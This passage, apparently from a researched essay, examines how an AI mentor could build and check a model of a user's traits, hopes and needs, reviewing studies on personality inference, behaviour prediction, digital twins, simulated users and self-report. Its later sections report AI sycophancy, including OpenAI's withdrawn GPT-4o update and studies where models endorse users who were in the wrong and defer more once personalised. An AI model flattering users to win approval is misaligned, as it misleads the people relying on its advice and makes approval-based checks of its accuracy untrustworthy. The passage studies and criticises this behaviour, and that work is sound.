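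In *Individual Text Corpora Predict Openness, Interests, Knowledge and Level of Education*, Hofmann, Jansen and colleagues (2024) downloaded the pages in the Google search histories of 214 people, which gave about five million words per person. They trained a small language model on each person's text and measured how closely the words in it related to personality words such as "wise". A neural network then predicted openness from these measurements.

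In the headline result, the chosen network explained 35% of the variation in openness among 35 people held out for testing, a correlation of 0.59. But when the researchers trained 100 networks with the same settings and different random starting points, the average correlation was only 0.28. The average is the better guide to how accurate a mentor could be, though even it may be slightly too high because the researchers selected the personality words using data from all 214 people, including the 35 in the test group.

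Judging by these studies, a mentor can infer something about temperament from browsing history, but probably less than from a conversation in which it asks the right questions. Openness may also be easier to infer this way than other traits, because it concerns people's interests, which show in what they read.

### Does the system give the same answer twice?

A mentor might read the same message twice and reach different conclusions about the engineer. Krzemińska, Butkiewicz and Komkowska (2026), in *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States?*, tested how often this happens. They divided 15 call-centre conversations into 552 segments and had three models each rate every segment four times on measures such as emotion, engagement and communication style.

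They measured repeatability with the intraclass correlation, which approaches 1 when nearly all the variation in scores comes from differences between segments and falls towards 0 when reruns of the same segment differ as much as different segments do. Only 31 of the 213 measures, or 15%, reached 0.9 in all three models. The models could still consistently disagree with one another on a measure that reached this level. All three gave nearly identical values for only nine measures.

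Averaging several runs helps because random errors partly cancel. If a single run has a reliability of 0.75, the average of four runs has a reliability of 0.92. A mentor could therefore read a conversation several times before adding anything to its user model, though this would take more compute. Averaging would not remove the differences between models. When four runs were averaged, 89 measures reached a reliability of 0.9 in all three models, but the models closely agreed on the values of only 19. The average repeatability of the personalisation measures also fell from 0.98 to 0.85 between two versions of Gemini. Over several years of mentoring, the company would probably replace the underlying model more than once, and the mentor's description of the engineer might change even if she had not.

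Krzemińska and colleagues tested passing states, not temperament. Repeatability also doesn't show that a rating is right. In the first interview study, Zhu and colleagues found that repeated runs gave almost the same trait scores, with reliabilities from 0.81 to 1.00, but those scores had little relation to the questionnaire results. An adviser that judged conscientiousness by sentence length would give the same text the same score every time, even if sentence length had nothing to do with conscientiousness.

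### The ceiling set by measurement error

Questionnaires also contain errors. The engineer might misread a statement, or answer on an unusually bad day. Psychologists treat each score as the sum of a true score and an error, and define reliability as the proportion of the variation in scores that comes from true differences between people. If the errors in two measures are unrelated, they spread the scores out without making the two measures move together. This lowers the correlation by a known amount:

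**observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second)**

If two measures have reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, their observed correlation can't be expected to exceed √0.48, or about 0.69, even if both capture exactly the same trait. A correlation of 0.5 would then be better than it looks, at nearly three-quarters of that maximum.

This ceiling explains only some of the weak results. In the 518 interviews, Zhu and colleagues estimated the questionnaire's reliability at 0.43 for openness and 0.69 for conscientiousness. At those reliabilities, even an error-free inference would correlate with the questionnaire at no more than about 0.65 and 0.83. Correcting for this unreliability would raise GPT-5 mini's correlation for conscientiousness only from 0.16 to 0.19. Random error in the questionnaire also would not turn a good inference about openness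 into a negative correlation.

The correction can also make a mentor look more accurate than it is. A developer can fairly correct for errors in the questionnaire, which aren't the mentor's fault, but shouldn't correct for errors in the mentor's inferences, because the mentor has to act on those inferences as they are. The formula also assumes that the two sets of errors are unrelated. If the engineer talked to the mentor and filled in the questionnaire on the same bad day, her mood could raise both neuroticism scores and make the mentor seem more accurate than it was.

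### Is the questionnaire the right criterion?

All these correlations measure agreement with what people say about themselves. Zhu and colleagues therefore describe their models' scores as predictions of self-reported traits rather than direct measurements of personality. Matšenas and colleagues call validation against self-report "inherently circular" because nobody can observe a person's true personality directly.

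In 2010 the psychologist Simine Vazire tested whether people are the best judges of their own traits. Participants rated themselves, and their friends and some newly met strangers rated them too. Vazire compared the ratings with test results and with the participants' behaviour in a laboratory. Participants judged their own anxiety better than their friends did, but the friends judged the participants' intelligence and creativity better than the participants themselves did. For visible traits such as talkativeness, all three groups were about equally accurate.

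Vazire explains this by saying that friends can't see most of what a person feels, while people find it hard to be honest with themselves about traits that are flattering to have. If so, the engineer's own answers are a good criterion for how much she worries, but a poorer one for how original her work is, or perhaps for how she treats people she disagrees with.

This matters more for a mentor than for most products, since part of a mentor's job is to notice things its user has missed. If the engineer believed she was easy to work with and her colleagues disagreed, a mentor that agreed with the colleagues would be scored as less accurate against her questionnaire, even if it was right. A mentor whose scores correlated perfectly with self-report could tell her nothing about her temperament that she hadn't already reported.

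If the user agreed, developers could ask a few people who know each user to fill in the same questionnaire about them. But friends may share a person's flattering view of herself, and a colleague sees her only at work. Her behaviour at work may still be what matters for advice about a management post.

David Funder's realistic accuracy model, from 1995, helps explain when any judge, human or machine, will get a trait right. The person must do something relevant to the trait, and the judge must have access to it, notice it and interpret it correctly. Funder treats the four steps as multiplying together, so if each went well 80% of the time, the whole process would succeed about 41% of the time. If any step failed completely, the whole process would fail.

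The chatbot experiment fits this account well. GPT-4 scored the transcripts in all three conditions, so its ability to interpret evidence stayed the same while the amount of relevant evidence in the conversations changed. Likewise, if the engineer deals with conflict only in meetings that the mentor never sees, a more capable model reading the same records may still misjudge how she handles it.

### Validating a measure without a gold standard

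Psychologists have long had to validate tests of things that nobody can observe directly. In 1955 Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl gave the standard account of how to do this, which they called construct validity. A theory of a trait makes many predictions about how the trait should relate to behaviour and to other traits, and a test gains support when its scores fit those predictions. If neuroticism is what psychologists think it is, people who score high on a test of it should react more strongly to bad news and get similar scores a year later. When a prediction fails, the test, the theory or the experiment may be at fault, so no single result can settle whether the test is valid.

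Some research on language models already goes beyond self-report in this way. Wright and colleagues found that the models' trait scores also predicted people's daily behaviour and mental health outcomes. *Automating Personality-Based Employment Interviews* describes a chatbot that interviews people about their past behaviour. Scores from the interviews somewhat improved predictions of work outcomes, even after allowing for the participants' self-reported traits. This suggests that the interviews contained useful information missing from the questionnaires, and comparing the scores with self-report alone would have treated that information as error.

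In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske added a more specific test, in which researchers measure several traits by several methods. Scores for the same trait should agree across methods, and should correlate more strongly than scores for different traits. Otherwise the scores may reflect the method rather than the traits. For example, a chatbot might give high scores on every desirable trait to anyone who wrote fluently.

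Hofmann and colleagues' results pass part of this test. Among the 35 held-out people, the chosen network's openness scores correlated at 0.59 with openness on the questionnaire, and at no more than 0.27 in either direction with the other four traits. But they inferred only one trait from search histories, so they couldn't show that the method distinguishes between traits. Matšenas and colleagues used the chat to score all five traits, and conscientiousness failed the test. When they grouped the scores by similarity, conscientiousness from the chat was grouped with extraversion instead of with conscientiousness from the questionnaire.

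The methods also need to be reasonably independent. If the engineer told a chatbot that she was disorganised and then said so in a questionnaire, the two results would agree because both recorded her opinion of herself. Two language models might agree because they had learned the same stereotypes from similar text. Agreement among her account, a colleague's ratings and her record of missed deadlines would be better evidence, since each could mislead for a different reason.

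### Why hopes and needs are harder

Even these indirect methods are difficult to use for hopes and needs. Researchers measure traits on a common scale, so they can compare the engineer with thousands of other people and calculate a correlation. There is no such scale for a hope she might have, such as running a particular department. Traits are also fairly stable, so a large difference between two tests a month apart usually points to error. But if the mentor inferred in March that she hoped to lead, and in April that she hoped to keep designing, one inference might be wrong, or she might have changed her mind.

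Agreement across methods is also hard to obtain. Colleagues can rate how calm a user is, but may know nothing about her private hopes. Her browsing fits several explanations equally well, and even Tempo checked the strivings it inferred only against the participants' own ratings.

The closest thing to a standard measure of hopes is probably a questionnaire about how much someone values things such as achievement or security. *Predicting demographics, moral foundations, and human values from digital behaviours* tried to infer values and moral traits from the web browsing and phone use of 7,633 people. It predicted demographic facts such as age and gender well, but values and moral traits less well. Even a perfect values score would leave much of the engineer's question unanswered, because someone who values achievement could pursue it by running a department or by designing better products.

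Needs are harder to establish than feelings, because a judgment about what someone needs also depends on a view of a good life. A questionnaire can ask the engineer whether she feels lonely or overworked, but her answers can't show that she needs more company or rest. Two psychologists could therefore agree completely about her temperament and present feelings, yet disagree about her needs.

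## Do predictions of behaviour or tests on simulated users show that the model is right?

A questionnaire can measure how much the engineer worries but can't establish what she hopes for. Her behaviour might be another way to check the model, because a mentor that understands her should be able to predict some of what she does. A held-out prediction is a forecast of data about a person that the system has not seen, such as whether she will read job adverts next Thursday. After Thursday, the system can compare the forecast with her browsing history.

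Prediction is also a convenient training signal. People perform thousands of actions on their phones and computers every week, and nobody has to label them, because each action shows what the person did next. A system trained to predict the engineer's next click is also not rewarded for telling her what she likes to hear.

### The logarithmic score

A good forecast gives a probability, so developers need a way to score probabilities. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what actually happened. It is measured in units called nats, and lower scores are better. If the system gave a 0.9 probability that the engineer would read adverts and she did, it scores 0.105. If she didn't, it scores 2.30, because it had given that result a probability of only 0.1.

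Under this rule, a system gets its lowest, and therefore best, expected score by reporting the probability it actually estimates. Suppose it estimates a 0.7 probability that she will read adverts. Its expected score is 0.611 if it reports 0.7, 0.765 if it reports a more confident 0.9, and 0.693 if it reports a less confident 0.5. In general, for an estimate p and a reported probability q, the expected score is −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q), which is lowest when q equals p.

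Some simpler scoring rules don't have this property. Suppose a system earned points equal to the probability it gave to what happened. For an event with a 70% chance, it would average 0.58 points by reporting 0.7, but 0.7 points by reporting certainty. A mentor trained that way would learn to sound sure of everything, so its probabilities would be no help in deciding when to ask the engineer a question. The Brier score also rewards honest probabilities, but it limits the penalty for a mistake, while the logarithmic score is infinitely bad if a system gives zero probability to something that then happens.

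### Predicting the next two minutes

The largest recent attempt to train on this kind of signal is *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues, 2026), which has the same lead author as the general user model study. It used 1.9 million screenshots from the phones of 20 people, collected over four weeks in 2021. An AI model turned these into about 360,000 written descriptions of actions, each covering roughly 15 seconds.

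Their system, LongNAP, reads a person's last 16 actions and predicts the next eight. It first writes a short note about what the person seems to be doing and uses it to search earlier notes. Then it revises its reasoning and makes a prediction. In one example, a researcher has just received reviews of a paper. LongNAP first writes that the researcher may revise the paper. It then retrieves notes that this person puts off writing, delegates work and prefers the messaging service Slack, and predicts that they will message their co-authors.

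During training, a second AI model compares the system's predictions with what the person later does and scores their similarity from 0 to 1. The system is then adjusted to make higher-scoring predictions more likely. Shaikh and colleagues trained a separate LongNAP for each person on two weeks of data, used the third week to tune it, and tested it on the fourth. Its predictions scored 0.38 on average. The same underlying model scored 0.21 after ordinary training on past actions, and the best other method, Gemini 3 Flash with examples from the person's history, scored 0.27.

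A score of at least 0.5 meant that the predicted and real sequences shared their main actions. LongNAP reached this level 17.1% of the time, and about 26% of the time when it was most confident. That is impressive given how many things a person might do next on a phone. But the engineer needs advice about the next two years, and these predictions cover only about two minutes of phone use.

Some people were much easier to predict than others, with average scores from 0.30 to 0.46. One of the two most predictable people used their phone almost entirely for online surveys, and Gemini scored 0.42 on that person without special training. A high score can therefore result from repetitive behaviour as much as from a good user model. *Behavioral Fingerprinting and Navigation Prediction in Web Browsing* (2026) reviews similar evidence that people keep returning to a small set of websites and that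 those with stronger habits are easier to predict.

Unlike the logarithmic score, the similarity score also doesn't require LongNAP to state a probability. LongNAP predicts one sequence of actions and does best by choosing a typical one. A mentor trained this way might learn to describe the engineer's usual evening well but never mention the small chance that she will apply for a job.

Shaikh and colleagues also point out that someone who habitually procrastinates may not want a system that helps them do it. They have released a simple assistant that carries out the actions LongNAP predicts, so some predictions could come true because the assistant acted on them.

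### Tests for a single owner

A proposal from June 2026, written in response to Gwern's essay, would test a personal model on recordings of its owner's screen. The proposal's author built a program that records the screen four times a second, along with the owner's typing and clicks and a webcam picture that might show where they are looking. The model would be given part of a session that was new to it, such as ten posts on Twitter, and would predict which ones the owner opened. It might also predict which sections of a technical article they would read, or which concepts they would look up.

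The author had recorded about eight hours and had no results yet. Tests like these seem better than predicting which app someone will open next, because the posts are new and the choice depends on the owner's knowledge and taste. But they might not show whether the model is right about the engineer's hopes. It could correctly predict that she would open a post about leaving engineering even if it had no information about whether she was making plans or just enjoying the gossip.

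Gwern argues that public benchmarks can't measure whether a system understands its owner, and that the only meaningful test follows one person over time. The suggested measures include perplexity, which is e raised to the average logarithmic score per word. If a model averages 3 nats per word on the engineer's new emails, its perplexity is about 20, the same as if each word were drawn from 20 equally likely options. Another measure is edit distance, or how much she changes the model's drafts.

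Gwern also lists "regret per query". Regret is how much worse a system did than it could have done if it had known what its owner wanted. Regret per query would presumably measure how serious the system's mistakes are relative to the number of questions it asks.

Regret comes closest of these measures to what a mentor needs, but calculating it requires knowing what the best choice would have been. Perplexity and edit distance are easier to measure, but they are weaker tests of whether the model has captured the user's hopes. A model could learn the engineer's favourite phrases and write emails that she sends unedited, even if it had no information about why she stays at her firm.

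### Digital twins and simple baselines

Researchers have tested predictions about individuals most thoroughly with digital twins. In the best-known study, first posted in 2024, an AI interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, and a language model then answered surveys as each of them would. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports that study's early headline result as a relative accuracy of 85%, which is the twin's accuracy divided by the person's own consistency when they answer the same questions again two weeks later. For example, if people repeat 80% of their answers and their twins match 68%, the relative accuracy is 85%.

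Dividing by consistency is fair, since a twin shouldn't have to predict answers that the person wouldn't repeat. But the ratio can make a twin seem more personal than it is. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), a later version of the same study, reports that people repeated 79.5% of their answers. Predicting the most common answer to each question for everyone, which uses no information about the individual, was right 59.3% of the time, a relative accuracy of 75%.

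| What the prediction used | Park and colleagues: exact matches on survey questions | Peng and colleagues: average closeness to the person's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 35% | 0.629 |
| Nothing about the individual | 59.3% | 0.734 |
| Demographic facts only | 60.4% | 0.746 |
| Full personal data | 72.8% | 0.748 |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | – |

In Park and colleagues' later version, which used Claude Opus 5.5, twins with both interviews and survey answers closed about two-thirds of the gap between the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer and the consistency with which people repeated their own answers, so the twins clearly contained information about individuals. The interviews directly stated the answers to about a tenth of the questions, and gave the model something to infer from for about four-tenths. For example, if a person mentioned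 being a student, the twin could guess that they had no supervisor at work.

Decision trees, a much older method that learns a series of simple rules, did almost as well, reaching 72.6% using demographic facts and other survey answers. They had the advantage of training on other people's answers to the same questions, which the twins didn't need. Still, a system can evidently predict a person's opinions this well without anything most people would call understanding.

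The twins' predictions were worse for games played for real money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the full twins' predictions were off by 0.29 on average, slightly more than the 0.28 error from guessing the group's average choice. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal how people see themselves without showing how they act when something is at stake. A mentor would face the same problem, since the engineer may speak warmly about leading people and still turn down the post.

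Peng and colleagues gave twins a harder test with 19 new studies on subjects from privacy to job applications. Each twin had its person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. The researchers scored how close each twin's answer was to its person's as 1 minus the size of the error divided by the range of the scale, so answering 6 instead of 5 on a seven-point scale scores 0.833. Twins with the personal answers averaged 0.748, compared with 0.746 for twins given only 14 demographic facts, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

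The personal data helped more with telling people apart. Across people, the full twins' answers had an average correlation of 0.20 with people's real answers, compared with 0.15 for demographics alone. If the answers followed a bell curve, predictions with a correlation of 0.20 would put a person on the correct side of the median about 56% of the time.

The two studies' results probably differ partly because Park and colleagues used a newer model and asked about social attitudes, which their interviews and surveys covered well. *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness* (2026) also found that twins could beat generic models and standard machine learning. Those twins used a person's past ratings of messages to predict how that person would rate other messages. Twins seem to do best when the new question resembles the old ones, and little in the engineer's records resembles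 a first offer of a management post.

Digital twins can give good average results while completely failing to model individuals. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, note that a set of twins could match a population's answers perfectly and still match them if someone shuffled the answers between people. When they checked twins against 12 behavioural studies, the twins could reproduce average effects but gave little information about which people differed from the average.

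An average error can also hide which users a model gets wrong. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, had four language models read the posts of 125 Facebook users and fill in a personality questionnaire as each user. GPT-4's average error for openness was 0.50 on a five-point scale, compared with 0.68 for scores drawn at random from the general population. But its error was about 0.2 for the most open quarter of users and 1.1 for the least open quarter. Some models did just as well without reading any posts. All four models are now old, but the method of checking is still useful. A mentor that treats everyone as roughly typical will have a fairly low average error, but it will fail the people who most need different advice from everyone else.

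### A choice that distinguishes two explanations

Even a twin that beat every baseline could be wrong about the engineer's hopes. Suppose one user model represents her as enjoying job adverts, and another represents her as wanting to leave her firm but being afraid to apply. Both give a 0.9 probability to her reading adverts on any evening. If she does read them on 90% of evenings, each model has an average score of −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1, or about 0.325 nats. A program that counts her past evenings and includes no theory about her gets the same score.

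Then a former colleague offers to introduce her to another employer. If she only enjoys looking, she has little reason to accept, so suppose the probability that she accepts is 0.05. If she wants to leave and is afraid of applying, an introduction removes part of what frightens her, so suppose the probability is 0.5. If she accepts, the odds that she wants to leave rise tenfold, which takes the probability from 50% to 91% if the odds were even to start with. If she declines, it falls only to about 34%, because a frightened person would decline half the time.

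A developer who looked only at average scores could easily miss this. Over a year of evenings and one accepted introduction, the model in which she enjoys looking would average 0.332 nats per prediction, and the model in which she wants to leave would average 0.326. Only the introduction distinguishes them, and it is one of 366 predictions. Because routine behaviour mostly tests whether the system has learned the routine, it would make more sense to find the rare choices that rival explanations predict differently and score those separately. Those choices can test a claim about someone's hopes.

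The result depends on the invented probabilities. If people who merely enjoy looking accept introductions a quarter of the time, perhaps out of politeness, her acceptance would only double the odds. It also wouldn't rule out that she likes her job but expects to lose it, since someone in that position might welcome an introduction too. The mentor would need different evidence to separate those explanations, such as her reaction to a guarantee that her job was safe.

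Knowing what the engineer turned down also helps to interpret what she chose. Reading an advert reveals more about her if she stopped watching a film to do it than if she was waiting for a train. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation*, argue that a choice is informative only relative to the alternatives the person could see. Their system reconstructs those alternatives from the web pages people saw while shopping on Amazon, proposes several explanations for each choice, and combines them into a description of the person.

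These descriptions predicted what people did and thought as well as or better than descriptions based on interviews and personality tests. That is useful to shopping sites, but if an account inferred from clicks predicts as well as one drawn from what people said about themselves, predictive success alone can't show which is closer to the truth.

Revealing choices are also rare. The engineer may face only a few in a year, far too few to show whether a mentor's probabilities are reliable. Developers could pool choices from many users and check, for example, whether people accept about half of the offers that their mentors predicted they had a 50% chance of accepting.

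### Invented users with known needs

Some researchers invent users, which avoids the problem of finding out what real people need. In *Mem-PAL*, Huang, Dai and colleagues (2025) used a language model to create 100 users, each with about nine months of activity logs and conversations in Chinese. Each request for help is short and leaves out two "implicit needs" that the language model wrote into the user's background. An assistant has to work out the full request from the history, pick the two solutions that suit the user best from a list of eight, and hold a conversation with a language model playing the user.

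*PRAGMA* (Yu, Koh and colleagues, 2026) sets a task closer to mentoring. It also uses 100 invented users, each with four requests for advice and a long history of conversations padded with irrelevant ones. In two kinds of request, the user's assumptions are sound. In the other two, the user either misremembers an event or proposes a decision that conflicts with how they have been changing. For instance, the engineer might say that supervising a trainee went well and ask how to prepare for a larger team, although she told the assistant in March that she hated supervising.

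A language model judged whether each reply was consistent with the user's history. These are the percentages of replies by GPT-5 mini that passed:

| What the model received | Uses past events | Corrects a false memory | Uses a long-term change | Questions a decision that conflicts with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The request only | 41 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| The whole history | 67 | 1 | 70 | 19 |
| The best search or memory system for each task | 98 | 8 | 81 | 42 |
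| A summary of the relevant evidence | 99 | 12 | 99 | 67 |

With a good memory system, the model usually fitted its advice to the user's past. However, 41% of the replies about past events passed even when the model had no history, which suggests that general advice was often good enough. The model was much worse at disagreeing with the user. Even when given a summary of the evidence, it corrected false memories only 12% of the time. A mentor that accepted whatever the engineer remembered could not do its job, though stronger models may do better.

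*PersonaLens* (Zhao, Vania and colleagues, 2025) tested older assistants on practical tasks, such as booking restaurants, for simulated users. The assistants completed about 90% of the simpler tasks, but most scored only around 2 out of 4 for tailoring their help to the user. Completing a task is therefore poor evidence that an assistant has used what it knows about someone.

Failing such a test is informative, because a system that can't find a planted need is unlikely to find a real one. Passing is weaker evidence. In Mem-PAL, a language model generated each user's needs and then the records that hint at them, so the records point to the answer. The engineer's profile, by contrast, doesn't include the right explanation of her adverts. Human checkers confirmed that Mem-PAL's records fitted the invented profiles, but they couldn't check whether a real person with those records would have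 those needs.

Simulated users also behave differently from real ones. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people carry out 165 customer-service tasks that researchers normally give to simulated customers. On an index of human-like behaviour and feedback with a maximum of 100, the best of 31 simulators scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. The simulators were too cooperative. They gave all their information at the start, were rarely unsure, and quietly adapted when the assistant made a mistake. As a result, the assistant succeeded more often with them than with people.

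A mentor tested on users like these might learn that one polite question is enough to uncover a need, but the engineer might change the subject or not know the answer. Even the 451 people were playing customers with goals the researchers had given them, so the study couldn't show how much harder it is to help someone who is still working out what they want.

An invented user's needs also stay as the designers wrote them. PRAGMA credits an assistant for objecting when a decision conflicts with the direction of the user's past, because its designers wrote that decision to be a mistake. If the engineer had said for three years that she would hate to manage people and then asked how to prepare for the management post, the same objection might be right, or she might have changed her mind. The mentor couldn't tell which from her history alone.

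## Does the person's own agreement show that the model is right?

The engineer's past conversations can't show whether she has changed her mind about managing people, but she could tell the mentor. It could show her its description of her and ask whether that is right. Researchers already rely heavily on this kind of evidence. When they tested general user models and Tempo, their only measure of accuracy was participants' ratings of inferences about themselves.

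### The case for asking her

The engineer has evidence that nobody else has. She remembers what she was thinking when she opened a job advert, and she knows about plans she has never mentioned. She might be able to say in one sentence whether she was browsing out of longing, curiosity or worry, which the mentor couldn't tell from her browsing alone, however much of it there was. She might even give an explanation the mentor had never considered, such as that she sends the good adverts to her sister, who is looking for work.

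She can also correct a mistake before the system builds on it. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, gave 12 language models three facts about each of 150 invented users and set them tasks such as choosing a birthday gift or describing the user's apartment. A separate model rated an average of 42% of the models' claims about the users as unsupported by those facts. The share ranged from 27% to 59% depending on the task. For example, a model told only that someone writes software, climbs and owns a cat might add that the person is probably single.

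Some of these guesses could be true, and asking a model to describe an apartment it has no information about encourages guessing. But the guesses can persist through longer conversations. In a small trial with only two invented users, the five models that accumulated guesses fastest later removed at most 5% of them. A real user could have deleted a guess such as "probably single" immediately.

Apart from its value as evidence, her agreement matters because she will have to live with the decision, so her aims are partly hers to set. If she says "I've decided to stay in engineering", she is committing herself as well as reporting a fact, and the commitment helps make the statement true. A mentor has no authority to override that decision because of her browsing history. But her own authority doesn't extend to everything in the user model. She can't decide, for example, how much rest she needs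 or why she has never applied for any of the jobs.

### Descriptions that fit everybody

In *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949), the psychologist Bertram Forer described a classroom experiment in which he gave 39 students a questionnaire on topics such as their hobbies, their reading and the secret hopes of their ideal person. A week later he gave each student a typed personality sketch with their name on it, without telling them that all the sketches were identical. Most of the 13 statements in the sketch came from an astrology book he had found at a news-stand. The students rated how well the sketch revealed their basic characteristics on a scale from 0 to 5. The average rating was 4.3, and 34 of the 39 students gave it a 4 or a 5.

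The students may well have been right about the individual statements. All but one agreed with "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself", and most people probably do. But a statement true of nearly everyone gives a mentor no reason to advise the engineer differently from anyone else.

Forer's figures suggest that a low overall rating from the engineer would be more informative than a high one. About 87% of the students gave the general sketch a high rating. Suppose that an accurate description written specifically for her would get a high rating 95% of the time, and that the mentor's description is equally likely to be of that kind or a general sketch. If she rates it highly, the probability that it is specific and accurate rises only from 50% to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.87), or 52%. If she gives it a low rating, the probability falls to 28%.

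The students also approved of the questionnaire itself, and their ratings of it were not significantly related to how many of the 13 statements they accepted. One student accepted only five and still gave the questionnaire a 4.

More recent experiments have produced similar results. In *Getting Students Interested in Psychological Measurement by Experiencing the Barnum Effect* (2024), 85% of 2,269 psychology students rated the effectiveness of a fake online test above the neutral point, and 77% were willing to use it in their future work. In *Super-Intelligence or Superstition?* (2024), Lee, Amores and colleagues gave 238 people fictitious predictions about how they would behave as investors, supposedly from AI, astrology or personality psychology. People generally found the AI predictions convincing, and rated them 0.66 points more valid than the astrological ones on a seven-point scale.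 They rated unfavourable predictions 1.19 points lower than favourable ones. If people judge descriptions of their character the same way, they could agree more with an invented compliment than with an accurate criticism.

### Explaining one's own behaviour

Knowing why the engineer reads adverts without applying would be especially useful to a mentor, but people can be wrong about why they do things. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed many examples of such mistakes. In one of their own experiments, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when the researchers suggested that it had mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

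Nisbett and Wilson also found that people often explained their own behaviour the same way as outsiders who had only heard about the situation. They concluded that people have little direct access to the causes of their behaviour and often rely on general theories about why anyone would act that way. If the engineer said she hadn't applied because she was too busy, she might be giving the reason anybody would think of. A language model would probably give the same reason, since it was trained on what people write about themselves. The engineer and the mentor might then agree because they shared a theory, and both be wrong.

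Her testimony is still useful. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people usually know more than observers do about their own feelings, plans and focus of attention. In 1980 K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon went further, arguing that people can report their thoughts accurately as they have them, but are more likely to make errors when they reconstruct or explain them later. So if the engineer reported that she felt sick whenever she opened an application form, the mentor should give that more weight than her theory about why.

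### Training on approval

A person's approval becomes weaker evidence once developers train a system to win it. Suppose the engineer approves of an accurate but unwelcome description 40% of the time and a flattering one 85% of the time. A system rewarded for each approval will learn to produce the flattering description whether or not it is true, so her approval will then be little evidence that the description is accurate.

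OpenAI had a problem of this kind in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, because the model had become sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy*, the update combined several changes, including some meant to make better use of memory and user feedback. It added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI thinks that together they may have caused the sycophancy. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company as saying that the changes weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

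Before the model's release, some testers thought it seemed slightly off. But users liked it in a trial, and their ratings persuaded OpenAI to launch it, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*. OpenAI had used approval both to train the model and to test it, so the test was likely to miss the fault that the training had introduced. Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* reports that the company later said one of its biggest lessons was how many people had started using ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice".

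Users may approve of agreement even when it harms their judgement. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, gave 11 language models accounts of personal disputes from an internet forum. The forum's members had decided that the writer of each account was in the wrong, but the models endorsed the writer's actions in 51% of cases on average.

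They then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model that either took their side or disapproved of what they had done. People who talked to the agreeable model rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, and were less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated its replies more highly, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Participants often described the sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest".

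Nobody could check who had been at fault in those conflicts. But in two other experiments, 1,605 people imagined being the person whom outsiders had judged to be wrong in a dispute, and an agreeable reply had similar effects. None of the experiments had a neutral condition, because people tended to take neutral replies as agreement. Some of the difference in ratings may therefore come from people marking down a model for criticising them. That would be just as much of a problem for a mentor, who sometimes has to criticise.

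### Learning from what users write next

A thumbs-down doesn't show what was wrong with a reply, but the user's next message often does. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, developed a method for training on such messages. They studied a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT and found that about 27% of users' messages were attempts to get a better answer by adding details or feedback. Only about 1% expressed satisfaction. Their method works as follows:

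1. A language model reads a user's past conversations and writes a persona, which is a short summary of what that user seems to prefer.
2. When the user replies with something like "Could you provide more details?", the model rewrites its previous answer to take the comment into account.
3. A second model scores both answers against the persona. If the rewrite scores lower than the original, the system discards it.
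4. Training makes the rewrite more likely, and the original less likely, for a user with that persona.

When a user gives no feedback, the system generates 64 answers, scores them against the persona, and trains on the best and worst.

In the last step, training raises the value of

**σ(β × [ln(P₁/P₀) − ln(R₁/R₀)])**

where P₁ and P₀ are the probabilities of the preferred answer now and before training, and R₁ and R₀ are the same probabilities for the rejected answer. The number β controls how strongly the difference counts, and σ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. The value starts at 0.5. If the preferred answer becomes twice as likely and the rejected one half as likely, it rises to 0.8 when β is 1.

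Ten people who compared the models' answers preferred the trained models' to the original's about 73% of the time. In an automated evaluation, the method raised the model's score by 23.4 points with poor examples removed, but by only 2.5 points with them left in.

This is a better use of feedback than counting thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but it has a weakness as a check on a user model, because nobody confirms the persona that the system uses to decide which answers are good. If the persona is wrong, training will make the model better at giving answers that suit the persona rather than the real user. The preferences that Jin and colleagues examined in detail also concerned style, such as whether someone liked concise or detailed answers, so a system could learn all of them without learning anything about a person's hopes.

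The next message can also be ambiguous. If the engineer answered an unwelcome remark about her evenings with "No, I send those adverts to my sister", she would be correcting the user model, but "Just help me write the letter" would not show whether the remark was true. The method could treat both answers as reasons to rewrite the reply, so it could discourage true remarks, as Coco's could.

### Does knowing the user make a system more agreeable?

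A user model could make sycophancy worse by helping the system predict what each person wants to hear. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, tested nine language models with and without a short description of an invented user. Another model then compared each pair of replies. These are the percentages of comparisons in which the personalised reply showed more of each quality, so 50% means that the description made no difference:

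| Task | Emotional validation | Hedging and deference | Acceptance of the user's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal advice | 66% | 70% | 27% |
| Judging a dispute | 64% | 68% | 51% |
| Debate | – | – | 70% |

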